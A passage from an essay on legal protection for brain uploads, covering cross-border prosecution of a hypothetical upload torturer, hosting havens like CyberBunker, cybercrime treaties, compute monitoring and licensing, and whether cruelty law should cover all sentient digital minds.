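His explanation of the weak demand is more useful for uploads. Customers who moved their data to Sealand were still subject to the courts where they lived or did business. A court can order any company that does business in its country to produce data the company controls, wherever the data is, and can jail managers who refuse. The company holding Ana's scan would gain little from an offshore server while its managers lived in Tennessee. But the employee had no customers, bank or office to lose, and a person who torments uploads for pleasure does not need any.

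### CyberBunker

The second haven, CyberBunker, lasted longer. The Dutchman Herman-Johan Xennt ran a data centre in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands until firefighters putting out a blaze there found an ecstasy laboratory. In 2013 a foundation he headed bought another bunker, with five underground floors, in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. Germany's Federal Court of Justice described the business in its appeal judgment, BGH (2023). CyberBunker promised to keep customers online "no matter what" and did not ask their names. It received more than 90% of its rent in bitcoin. Staff left about 80% of complaints unread and answered police enquiries late or not at all. After one enquiry about a drug market, Xennt and a son destroyed the server's hard disk.

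CyberBunker's rules excluded child pornography and terrorism, but the trial court found that some customers were distributing child pornography anyway. A host that never looks at what its customers do cannot enforce its own rules, so it could not enforce a ban on tormented uploads either.

The bunker stood on German soil, so it was subject to German law. Police investigated for years, partly through undercover officers, and arrested much of the group at a restaurant in the town. More than 600 officers took part in the September 2019 raid, according to Data Center Dynamics' *German court convicts eight over illegal bulletproof data center*. CoinDesk's *German Police Seize Second Crypto-Fueled Cyberbunker* (2019) reports that police also searched sites in the Netherlands, Poland and Luxembourg.

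Prosecutors charged eight people with aiding some 249,000 criminal transactions (*German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub*, DW, 2021). In December 2021 the regional court in Trier acquitted them of that charge and convicted them only of belonging to a criminal organisation. Xennt got five years and nine months, and the lightest sentence was one year, suspended. Under German law, an accomplice must intend to help and must also know the essential features of the crime, or at least accept that it may be happening. *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet* (Safferling, 2023) discusses this requirement of "double intent". The trial court found that the defendants had not known what was on the servers in question while they were helping to run them.

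The BGH upheld both the convictions and the acquittals in September 2023. It held that the rule protecting hosts from liability for content they do not know about does not cover a business designed from the start to shield crime from the state. It sent back only the question of whether to confiscate some of the equipment, which the trial court had refused to do because it found the prosecutors' list too vague.

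Prosecutors opened 227 cases against the customers but dropped most because they could not identify the suspects, according to *Darknet operators of cyber bunker convicted and sentenced in Germany*. If one of those customers had run Ana's instances there, that person might never have been identified. The operators could have defended themselves against a charge of aiding torture by proving that they had avoided learning what their customers did. The law on criminal organisations would not have applied to the employee either, because it requires an organisation to have more than two members.

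### Which country could prosecute

A state can apply its law to acts abroad more easily than it can send police there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court ruled that Turkey could try a French officer over a collision at sea, but said that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Tennessee could therefore make it a crime to run a stolen scan anywhere in the world, but its police could not search the employee's server in another country without that country's help.

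**Territorial jurisdiction** covers what happened inside a state's borders. Tennessee could prosecute the employee for copying the file, because that happened there. The hour of torture happened in another country, and if that country has no law on uploads, it wasn't a crime there. Tennessee could partly close this gap by increasing the penalty for copying a scan if the thief later runs it. A judge in Nashville could then consider what happened abroad when sentencing the thief for the copying.

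**Nationality jurisdiction** lets a state prosecute its citizens for what they do abroad. The United States already does this for torture and the sexual abuse of children, and France does it for cloning. This would apply to the employee only if the employee were a citizen of a country with such a law. Some states also claim jurisdiction when the victim is a citizen. An instance has no nationality, so a statute should let the original's nationality count instead.

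The employee could object to being tried for something that was legal where it happened, but only weakly, because the employee stole the scan from Tennessee and knew whose mind it was. The objection would be strong if the employee had lived abroad all along and had no connection with Tennessee.

A state with jurisdiction still needs custody of the suspect. Most extradition treaties require **dual criminality**, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries, though the two laws may name it differently. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread from the Philippines to millions of computers. Investigators soon identified a suspect, Onel de Guzman, but the Philippines had no law against releasing a virus. Philippine prosecutors dropped the case, and the United States could not extradite him. The Philippines passed a law within weeks, but it did not apply to what he had already done.

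Ana's case would probably go better than this at first, because most countries now punish the theft of data. But a country usually extradites someone only for the offences in the request. If it sent the employee back for copying the file, Tennessee could not then charge them with torturing the instances. The employee might also argue that a longer sentence for running the scan would effectively punish them for that same charge. The only reliable solution is for more countries to pass similar laws, starting with those that have the most data centres.

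### The duty to prosecute or extradite

The UN Convention against Torture was meant to deny torturers a safe haven. Article 5 requires each party to establish jurisdiction over torture on its territory or by its nationals, and over any suspected torturer on its territory whom it does not extradite. A party may also establish jurisdiction when the victim is its national. Article 6 requires the state where a suspect is present to detain them if the circumstances justify it, and to begin an inquiry. Under Article 7, that state must either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Article 8 makes torture an extraditable offence in every extradition treaty between the parties.

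The case of Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, tested these rules. He fled to Senegal in 1990, and for years Senegal neither tried him nor extradited him to Belgium, which wanted to try him. Belgium took Senegal to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2012 that Senegal must prosecute Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2016.

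The court held that Belgium did not have to show that any victim was Belgian, because every party to the Convention has an interest in seeing the others comply. This reasoning would help uploads, which have no government of their own to complain for them. But the current Convention would not cover the employee, because its definition of torture requires a public official's involvement and a victim who is a "person". A protocol for uploads could remove both obstacles and carry over Articles 5 to 8.

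The procedure is also slow. More than 25 years passed between Habré's flight and his conviction, and a fast instance could experience that time as millennia. A protocol should therefore require a state to secure any surviving instances within days of a credible report, before anyone decides where to hold the trial.

### Getting evidence from another country

The **Budapest Convention**, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, is the main treaty on computer crime. It has about 80 parties, not including Russia or China. Parties must criminalise acts such as accessing a computer system without right. They must also have the power to order the quick preservation of data, and must staff a contact point around the clock for requests from abroad. These powers cover electronic evidence of any crime, not only hacking.

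The convention would probably help with the theft of Ana's scan. If the server was in a member country, Tennessee's prosecutors could ask, through the American contact point, for its logs to be preserved that night. But the other country could refuse to hand over evidence of the torture because it had no such crime. "Preserving data" is also ambiguous when the data is a running instance. If technicians only freeze the disk, the instance may continue to suffer, so prosecutors should ask them to pause it and save its state.

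In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it kept in Dublin, and a federal appeals court later held that the warrant did not cover them. Congress ended the dispute in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by passing the **CLOUD Act**, which requires providers to hand over data they possess or control, wherever they store it. The Act put into statute the principle that had defeated HavenCo. It also allows agreements under which a foreign government's police can seek data directly from American providers, and the United Kingdom and Australia have signed such agreements.

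If the employee had rented a server from an American cloud company, investigators could have used the Act to get the logs without asking the country where the server was. They could not have used it if the employee owned the server, because there would have been no provider that could be ordered to hand over the logs.

The **UN Convention against Cybercrime** could eventually cover countries that will never join the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. More than 60 states signed it there, but the United States did not. States can still sign until 31 December 2026. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. States were slow to begin ratifying it, so it was almost certainly not in force in early December 2026.

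Besides listing its own offences, the treaty requires parties to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Running a scan without consent would qualify if it had the 14-year maximum suggested earlier, but possessing a scan would not if its maximum were three years. A country could still refuse to help if the conduct was not a crime under its own law. The General Assembly has asked for a supplementary protocol on further offences, which would be a natural place for crimes against uploads, but the parties can adopt one only when there are at least 60 of them.

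Human rights organisations oppose the treaty because governments could use it to pursue critics and minorities whose conduct they punish as a serious crime. This objection is stronger for uploads, because an uploaded dissident is electronic data under a computer crime treaty, and a government could ask for a copy as evidence. The CLOUD Act has a similar flaw, since a provider that produced a copy of an instance would be creating another one for the police to run. No such law should require anyone to hand over scans or instances, and requests should be limited to logs and other records about them.

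### Finding a server nobody has reported

All of these tools depend on somebody knowing about the crime. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity. The judges heard from survivors who had reached Europe and saw photographs that a defector had smuggled out of Syria. Ana's instances could not flee, they remembered nothing after the reset, and nobody had reported them missing because Ana herself was at home.

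The amount of computing would be the best clue that someone was running one of the first uploads. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of chip used in AI data centres. It would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times normal speed. A thousand instances would need at least 10 million chips, too many to hide on a private server, and would still run at only a twentieth of the speed in Ana's case. Even one instance would draw about 7 megawatts for the chips alone, enough to power more than 5,000 American homes.

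The estimate is rough, and chips improve. If the requirement fell a thousandfold, the hardware for one upload would fit in a basement. Duties on large computing providers would therefore work best in the early years, and legislators should not rely on them permanently.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They were concerned with catastrophic risks to society rather than the abuse of uploads, but an early arrival would also make abuse easier to detect. If emulation arrived while it still needed a data centre, police would have years to learn how to find illegal instances, whereas if it arrived after computing had become cheap, any thief with a scan could run it at home from the start. However, an earlier arrival would also leave less time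 to pass the laws that police would enforce, so the argument supports early legislation at least as much as early emulation.

### Duties on hosts and computing providers

A provider can tell how many chips a customer is using, and for how long, without reading the customer's data. The law could require it to verify the identity of anyone renting enough computing to run a human mind, and to ask what the computing is for. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report large AI training runs. A customer who lied would commit an offence that prosecutors could prove without showing that anything had suffered. A provider that did not ask would also commit an offence, which would remove the advantage CyberBunker's operators got from knowing so little.

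Most customers at that scale would be training or running ordinary AI models, so few of those named in the declarations would be suspects. The declarations would be useful mainly after a tip-off, when police could check whether a suspect had rented suitable machines.

Hosts should also have to report what they do learn. American providers must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but they do not have to search for it. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires hosts to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A law on uploads could copy this arrangement if it named instances as victims. This duty would not help with the employee, who was both the host and the customer.

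Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, suggests that investigators might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. This could also expose privately owned servers, but it would considerably reduce privacy. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to point a thermal imager at a house to look for a cannabis grower's lamps. A federal appeals court later found that frequent readings from smart meters can reveal what people do at home. Monitoring industrial buildings that use several megawatts would intrude on few people, but if an upload one day needs no more power than an electric heater, police could find it this way only by monitoring every household, which the law should not allow.

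### Licensing

A government could require a licence from anyone who runs an upload. The main benefit would be to make running one without a licence a crime in itself. Licensed hosts would have to keep tamper-evident logs, register each scan and instance, and hold only the scans they were authorised to have. The rule needs one exception, for uploads that own and run their own hardware, because otherwise the state could end an upload's life by refusing to renew its permit.

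Chomanski doubts that central regulators would protect uploads. Companies that profit from uploads would try to influence who gets a licence. Officials can be ignorant or self-interested, and studies of child protection services have not found that mandatory reporting and investigations affect children's well-being. Chomanski would rather let uploads pay competing protection agencies, or choose their citizenship, so that agencies and governments would have to treat uploads well to keep receiving their money.

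This might work for an upload with a job and a connection to the outside world. It would not have helped Ana's instances, which had no income and could not call anyone. Chomanski also proposes, for emulated animals, that outsiders could sue on behalf of an abused emulation and keep part of the damages. This would suit stolen copies better, because it would give investigators a reason to look for victims who cannot pay. Chomanski admits that it could also make abuse profitable for the people who find it. A fixed reward for reporting, paid only if the informant did not contribute to the abuse, would reduce that risk.

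The evidence against regulators is weaker than it sounds because it concerns children living in millions of private homes, while the first hosts of uploads would be a small number of large, conspicuous companies.

### Inspections

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture gives a UN subcommittee, and an independent body in each member state, the right to visit any place where people are or may be deprived of their liberty, even if no one has complained. Inspectors can choose which places to visit and whom to interview, and can speak to detainees in private. No one may punish a detainee for talking to them.

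The Protocol covers detention that a public authority orders, consents to or acquiesces in. A lawyer could argue that a government consents to what happens on servers it has licensed, which would bring private hosts under the Protocol. But the text protects "persons", which might not include uploads, so a new agreement would be safer.

Inspectors would need to compare the machines' activity with the register, check the logs for resets and changes of speed, and talk privately to instances they had chosen themselves. They should come without warning, because a day's notice would give a host 100 subjective days with an instance running at 100 times normal speed. That instance would also wait 100 subjective years between annual inspections, so the law should require hosts to keep continuous logs of fast instances and send copies to the inspectorate.

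States do not always cooperate with inspections they have agreed to. In 2022 the UN subcommittee suspended a visit to Australia after officials in New South Wales and Queensland kept it out of some facilities, and it later cancelled the rest of the visit. A thief would not tell inspectors where a stolen upload was being run. Inspections therefore protect uploads only from licensed hosts, though those hosts may hold most of the world's uploads.

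### A call for help

In the United States, a mobile phone must be able to call 911 even if nobody is paying for its service. The law could likewise require that every upload be able to contact a public body at any time, regardless of its contract with the host. The message should go into a record that the host cannot alter, so that the complaint would survive even if the host later reset the upload and erased its memory of complaining.

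If an official took ten minutes to answer a call for help, an instance running at 100 times normal speed would experience a wait of almost 17 hours. A call should therefore pause the instance, if it wishes, until someone is ready to help. This would also let it stop pain at once without relying on the host.

A host might still block the channel or frighten an instance into not using it. The public body should therefore expect regular contact from each registered instance and treat silence as a reason to investigate. An instance that wanted to be left alone could send a brief signal with no content. These checks would not reveal a stolen copy, because it would not be registered.

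### The cost in privacy

Monitoring a server is a more serious intrusion when the server is running a mind. An official who could inspect an instance's memory to check that it was not suffering could also learn its political opinions and whom it loved. Few humans would accept a device in their heads that let the government check on them, even for their own safety. Routine monitoring should therefore be limited to what is done to the instance from outside, such as how fast it is run and whether it is reset or copied. Reading its mind should require its consent or, if it cannot communicate, a judge's approval.

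Anyone who obtained a central register could see which companies held whose scans, and a hostile government could use it to find its exiled opponents. To reduce this risk, the register could list each scan under a code instead of a name, and the original's trustee could keep the record of which code belongs to whom.

### What technology would have to do

A sceptic about all these measures would argue that no police force can find every private server, so uploads will be safe only if thieves cannot run the copies they steal. In 2014 Sandberg proposed that uploads should own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, supported by encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski replies that fallible people would still have to enforce such rules. That is true of ownership, but encryption that works protects a stolen upload without relying on anyone's goodwill.

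The same technology can protect an abuser. HavenCo hoped to offer a "secure execution environment" in which customers' data stayed encrypted even while a computer was processing it, so that the company could not tell what they were doing. This would protect an upload that held its own keys from the host, but it would also have protected the employee from the police. The law should therefore regulate who may hold the keys to a mind. It could require hosts to encrypt every stored scan, and divide the keys so that nobody could start an instance without the original's trustee. A running instance should control the keys to its own memory, with a guardian taking over if it is incapacitated.

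Whether this would be enough depends on how well computers can be secured. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, and destabilising if computing is easy to steal. They also think publishing the technology makes it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is unavoidable. They tentatively favour open research and free software.

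Open software would let outsiders confirm that an upload host's system contained the emergency channel and kept accurate logs, but it would also give a thief a working emulator. A legislature could require hosts to publish their code while keeping strict control over scans and keys, since no one could use the code to torment Ana without her scan. If the company had divided the keys, the file the employee took out of Tennessee would not have run.

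## Whether the protection should cover uploads alone or every sentient digital mind

The offences proposed so far protect only running emulations of human brains. If the employee had tormented a thousand conscious programs not copied from humans, none of those offences would apply. This gap may matter before uploading does, because experts mostly expect the first sentient software to come from ordinary machine learning.

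### Which minds may come first

In early 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* asked 67 experts when computers would first have subjective experience, counting only systems with roughly a human's capacity for well-being. The median answers were a 20% chance by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. The experts gave brain simulations an 88% chance of being capable of experience in principle, the highest for any kind of system, compared with 70% for machine learning. But they thought machine learning was more likely to get there first, at 50% compared with 15% for brain simulations.

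The survey probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important. However, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public a similar question, and the median respondent in each group also gave a 50% chance by 2050.

Two papers from late 2026 disagree about what the law should do if such systems appear. Both are mainly about AI not copied from a human, so their arguments may not all apply to uploads.

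### The case against rights for AI

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre think that making AI systems legal persons would be unjustified and disastrous. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they argue that natural personhood depends on a particular kind of consciousness, that of a single subject who lasts over time and whose experiences feel good or bad. They think the architecture of today's artificial neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. Even if the networks are conscious, they argue, it is the wrong kind of consciousness, since a frontier system resembles a swarm more than one lasting subject.

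They also discuss juristic personhood, the kind companies have. Delaware is exploring a form of company run entirely by an AI agent. Companies have gained many person-like rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and the AI could use them all. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, adds that AI systems could use almost any right to press for more, and that if they could vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves.

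The argument about consciousness mostly supports an upload's claim to protection. If an instance of Ana is conscious, it is a single subject with a continuing life, and a thousand instances are a thousand such subjects. Hoel also thinks it inappropriate to rule out personhood merely because a mind runs on silicon. The argument from architecture could support or weaken the upload's claim, because the emulated brain has a brain's architecture but the server running it doesn't.

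Requiring a subject to last over time makes sense for voting and contracts, but it's hard to see why it should matter for pain. One of Hanson's spurs might exist for only two hours, but someone could still torture it the whole time.

The worry about cloned voters applies fully to uploads and is a strong reason not to give every new instance a vote. But protecting instances from torture gives nobody power over an election, so the worry does not justify denying them that protection.

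A harder problem is the slippery slope from protection against torture to further rights. Britain has had a law against cruelty to cattle since 1822 without giving cattle political rights, but cattle can't campaign for them. An upload could campaign very well, since it would remember being a citizen. Hoel, though, fears that AI systems will gain full personhood even if they don't deserve it. By Hoel and Aguirre's own test, an upload might deserve it, in which case further rights would be more an overdue correction than a danger. Hoel and Aguirre also separate powers, such as voting and holding property, from protections, such as the one against torture. A legislature worried about the slope could grant only the protections.

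### The case for rights with an off-switch

Some prominent AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, fear that if AI systems had rights, nobody could lawfully switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that ordinary human rights law already deals with this problem. They don't recommend building such systems, and they don't think any current system qualifies as a person. Their argument runs as follows:

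1. Governments have a duty to protect people's lives, and this includes protecting them from AI.
2. Only natural persons raise the problem, because a state can already dissolve a company.
3. An AI system that qualified as a natural person would have a right to continue existing, much as humans have a right to life.
4. Pausing the system while saving its state leaves that right intact. The pause restricts only its liberty, which the law also restricts in quarantine and psychiatric detention.
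5. Courts generally require the least restrictive measure that works, so they would usually allow a pause and forbid deletion.
6. The pause must come with due process. An agent chosen in advance would speak for the paused system, a board would review the case at intervals, and the government might have to justify each extension.

Alexander and Simon mention uploads only once, when they suggest that people choosing fair rules without knowing who they would be might want a right to continued existence, particularly if humans could one day upload themselves. But the argument suits uploads well, because it depends on the difference between pausing and deleting, which is just as important for Ana's instances, and because the agent would do much the same job as the trustee in her directive. Alexander and Simon also suggest a right to keep "a single, unified identity", which could support a ban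 on unauthorized copying.

Some details would have to change for uploads. Their AI system might need a strong inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises to qualify as a person. Ana had her rights before the scan whether or not she kept her promises, and an upload of a habitual liar should be as safe from torture as anyone else. They also propose retraining as the equivalent of compulsory psychiatric treatment, though they expect it to be controversial. Retraining an upload would mean editing a human mind against its will, which a law on uploads should treat as a serious crime.

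They also underestimate how much a pause would harm an upload, because they think a suspended system gives up no future opportunities. An instance of Ana that a court paused for ten years might miss its daughter's childhood and its father's last years, even though it would feel no time pass. Judges should therefore count the calendar time that an upload loses, as they would for a human prisoner.

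The biggest limitation is that human rights law mainly restrains governments, and Alexander and Simon set aside its application between private parties. Their procedures would stop the police from deleting the surviving instance without a hearing but would not have applied to the employee, so uploads would still need the protection of criminal law.

### Protecting only uploads

The narrowest rule would protect only minds copied from human brains. It is easy to define, since only the file's origin matters. Another argument for it is continuity. Ana already had a right not to be tortured, so if the instance is Ana, the law only has to preserve that right. This argument is weaker if the instance is someone new.

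A court could also apply this rule even if it doubted that software can be conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. A judge who agreed would have to acquit the employee under a law that protected only sentient software, but could still convict under a law that protected emulations of human brains.

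*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) goes further and denies that software can ever be conscious or have moral status, because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly, whereas living things change irreversibly and cannot be paused. This view would exclude every upload from protection, but it confuses what a mind is like with what other people can do to it. An instance that nobody ever resets would accumulate experiences and lose memories just as Ana does. Human patients would still be conscious if doctors could return their brains to last week's state.

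The strongest objection to protecting only uploads comes from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Under their principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functions and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. This supports giving an upload the protection a human has. Their principle of ontogeny non-discrimination extends this to beings that differ only in how they came to exist. If engineers designed a program from scratch with the same functions and conscious experience as Ana's instance, it would have the same moral status, but a law limited to uploads would let anyone torture it because it had no human original.

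A defender of an uploads-only law could answer that we have better reason to think an emulated human brain can suffer than that a chatbot can. That is a fair reason to start with uploads, but it would not justify excluding other digital minds once there was good evidence that they could suffer too.

### Protecting every sentient digital mind

The broadest rule, giving every sentient digital mind the same rights, fits both principles but would be hard to apply. *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (Naaman and Pasquale, 2026) argues that tests alone cannot show whether a system experienced something, so the answer will always depend partly on human judgement. Chatbots are especially hard to judge because they learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, so a chatbot could describe agony convincingly whether or not it felt any.

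In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers AI systems that might be persons or might fall far short of personhood. He thinks they leave us with a catastrophic choice. If we give them full rights, we may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests, but if we refuse, we may commit terrible wrongs against persons.

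The other difficulty is how many digital minds there could be. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can be copied as fast as someone can supply the hardware, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans. If their population doubled every month, one mind would become more than a billion in two and a half years. If each mind got an equal vote or an equal income, most of the votes or income would go to whoever copied fastest. Some digital minds might also get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

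The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* also expected rapid growth. If a machine learning system became the first digital mind by 2040, their median estimate was that digital minds would together match the capacity for well-being of a billion humans within five years. Some experts suggested in comments that brain simulations might face more barriers to multiplying. That seems right for early uploads if each needs thousands of chips.

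The number of digital minds is a serious problem for votes, income and anything else that people have to share, but much less so for a ban on torture, because not torturing a billion minds takes no more resources than not torturing one. A right to keep running falls in between, since somebody has to pay for the electricity. A legislature could therefore ban cruelty to every sentient digital mind without promising to run all of them forever.

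### Protecting without personhood

As Alexander and Simon note, many states already protect animals without making them persons. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it a crime to cause unnecessary suffering to a protected animal, with a maximum sentence of five years. A person can be guilty even if they didn't know the act would cause suffering, as long as they ought to have known. A court can also take the animal away and ban the offender from keeping others, and similar penalties would be useful against someone who abused software.

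The Act covers vertebrates, but ministers can extend it to other animals if they are satisfied, on scientific evidence, that those animals can feel pain or suffering. This suits digital minds better than letting each jury decide. Experts would assess a whole kind of software in advance, so its makers and users would know whether the law protected it.

Others have proposed splitting up personhood for AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart, much as Kurki does for legal persons generally. Schwitzgebel's *Debatable AI Persons* considers "patchy rights", under which an AI system might have full protection against assault and murder but no right to own property. Schwitzgebel finds this more workable than scaling rights to probability, so that a system with a 15% chance of being a person gets 15% of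 a person's rights. If the penalty for cheating such a system were reduced in the same proportion, cheating it could be profitable.

A company can make a rule of this kind without a law. According to Naaman and Pasquale, Anthropic recently banned abusive behaviour toward its models. But a company's rule binds only its own customers, so it would not bind someone who had stolen a scan.

Animal law would nevertheless protect uploads too little. The 2006 Act allows the owner of a healthy animal to have it killed humanely, so a host with the same freedom could painlessly delete Ana's instance whenever it liked. The Act bans only "unnecessary" suffering, and a company might argue that its experiments on uploads were necessary. Animals are also property, which uploads should not be. It should therefore also be an offence to copy, run, alter or delete an upload without authorization, and torture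 should be banned with no exception for useful research.

Unlike a dog, whose owner feeds it, an upload also has to pay for its hardware. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues for giving advanced AI basic private-law rights, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property, partly because systems with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with humans. Uploads have a simpler reason to want these rights, since an instance without money depends on whoever runs the server. These rights can wait a little, because a guardian could hold money for an upload from the start, and a ban on torture should not have to wait for new property law.

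### Four hard cases

| Case | Uploads only | Same rights for all sentient digital minds | A law like animal cruelty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's scan, edited until none of her memories remain | Covered only if later edits don't end protection | Covered if sentient | Covered against suffering, but not against painless deletion |
| A blend of Ana and another person | Covered, though it may not continue either life | Covered if sentient | The same |
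| An emulated mouse | Not covered | Covered if sentient, with many rights it cannot use | Covered, much as a living mouse is |
| An AI trained to imitate Ana | Not covered | Depends on evidence of sentience | Covered only if regulators have added that kind of software |

**The edited upload** exposes a loophole in the definition of a scan suggested earlier, which requires data that preserve a substantial part of someone's memories or character. The employee could erase Ana's memories and personality, keep the parts of her brain that produce pain, and argue that what remained was not a scan. The law should say that a mind made from a human scan stays protected however anyone later alters it.

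A company could make a blend by combining Ana's medical knowledge with another person's patience. Making it should require consent from both of them. Once it is running, neither should control it, because it has interests of its own and may not be a continuation of either. The blend is the clearest case of an upload that deserves protection even though continuity with an earlier person cannot easily explain why.

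**Emulated mice** show why sentient minds don't all need the same protection. British law lets licensed laboratories do some painful experiments on living mice. If the law banned all such experiments on emulated mice, researchers would have a reason to go back to living ones, and no mouse would be better off. Licensing the experiments and limiting the pain, as the law does for living mice, would be more sensible. Sandberg's rule of treating an emulation like the system it emulates leads to the same conclusion.

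**The imitator** may be the most persuasive of the four because it could beg for mercy in Ana's words, but its pleading would show only that it learned how she writes. It should have the same protection as other chatbots of its kind, however closely it resembles her.

None of the three rules handles all four cases well. The best approach would be to protect every digital mind from cruelty once there is good evidence that its kind can suffer, and to give uploads the further offences as well. A statute might read:

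> (1) It is an offence to cause unnecessary suffering to a protected digital mind. (2) A running emulation of the brain of a human or other vertebrate is a protected digital mind. Regulations may add other kinds of software if scientific evidence shows that they can probably suffer. (3) Inflicting severe suffering on a mind made from a scan of a human brain is unnecessary whatever the purpose, and later changes to that mind do not remove its protection. (4) This section does not give any digital mind a right to vote or hold property, and applies despite any law that denies personhood or sentience to software.

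The fourth subsection should reassure some supporters of the state laws against AI personhood, and stop a defendant from using those laws as a defense. It would not satisfy Hoel and Aguirre, who distrust almost any right for AI. But the statute would let people switch off a dangerous chatbot and would not give any chatbot power to act in the world.

### What the public would accept

Americans are divided about rights for AI, and more of them seem willing to protect it from harm than to give it legal standing. By 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, according to a survey of 3,500 people over two rounds. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,061 American adults and found that only about a third would give sentient AI personhood or the right to sue in at least some cases, fewer than for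 any other group in the survey, including animals and corporations. Law professors were also less in favour of protecting sentient AI than of protecting animals or the environment.

A smaller poll found a similar split. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports that 38% of respondents thought some very advanced AI systems should have limited rights, 34% thought none should have any, 8% favoured rights similar to a human's, and 20% were unsure. The September 2025 poll covered only 353 people, all of whom had used AI for mental health or emotional support, so they may be unusually sympathetic to AI.

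The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* expect this pattern to continue. Their median forecast was that ten years after the first digital mind, half of citizens would want basic protection from harm for such minds, but only 30% would want civil rights for them. One comment compared this with farm animals, whose suffering many people condemn even though they still buy the meat. Many people might therefore support a cruelty law, but only weakly, which is a reason to pass one before any industry depends on breaking it.

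These figures concern AI in general, so they may not reflect attitudes to uploads. People might care more about an upload of a neighbour than about a chatbot, or they might find the upload more disturbing.

### Forbidding such minds altogether

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He wanted to prevent an explosion of suffering, since a machine could be miserable in ways its makers don't recognise, and they could copy it many times before finding out.

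In 2023, 69% of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI. When *Futures with Digital Minds* asked experts about a moratorium on digital minds until 2040, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it, the median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of 65 thought it would be bad. Supporters wanted time to improve the science and build institutions, and thought little would be lost by waiting because non-conscious AI could still advance. Opponents worried that digital minds would then arrive when more was at stake.

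Hoel (2026), in *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI*, proposes an engineering version of the ban, in which developers would deliberately build AI with as little potential for consciousness as possible. For example, they could make it work more like a lookup table, which finds stored answers instead of working them out. They would not first have to solve the problem of consciousness, because they would design the system so that no theory could plausibly count it as conscious. If every developer succeeded, emulated brains would be the only sentient software left, and it would hardly matter whether the law protected uploads alone or every sentient digital mind.

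The same technique would defeat the purpose of an upload, because someone who has their brain scanned in the hope of surviving death does not want a lookup table that talks like them. A host might sell a lookup table as an upload because it is cheaper to run, so the law should make hosts disclose which one they are offering.

Metzinger's ban would also forbid uploading, even for a dying person who asked for it. This is a serious drawback, because the person may have no other chance of surviving. There is still a good case for a temporary ban on human uploads, since the first emulations may be faulty. Researchers could begin with small animals, under a licence that limits pain, and legislators could lift the ban once emulations of mammals have run for years without signs of distress.

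A moratorium should not replace the ban on torture, because someone willing to steal a scan will also ignore a moratorium. The failure of the UN treaty on cloning suggests that it would be safer to pass the two separately.
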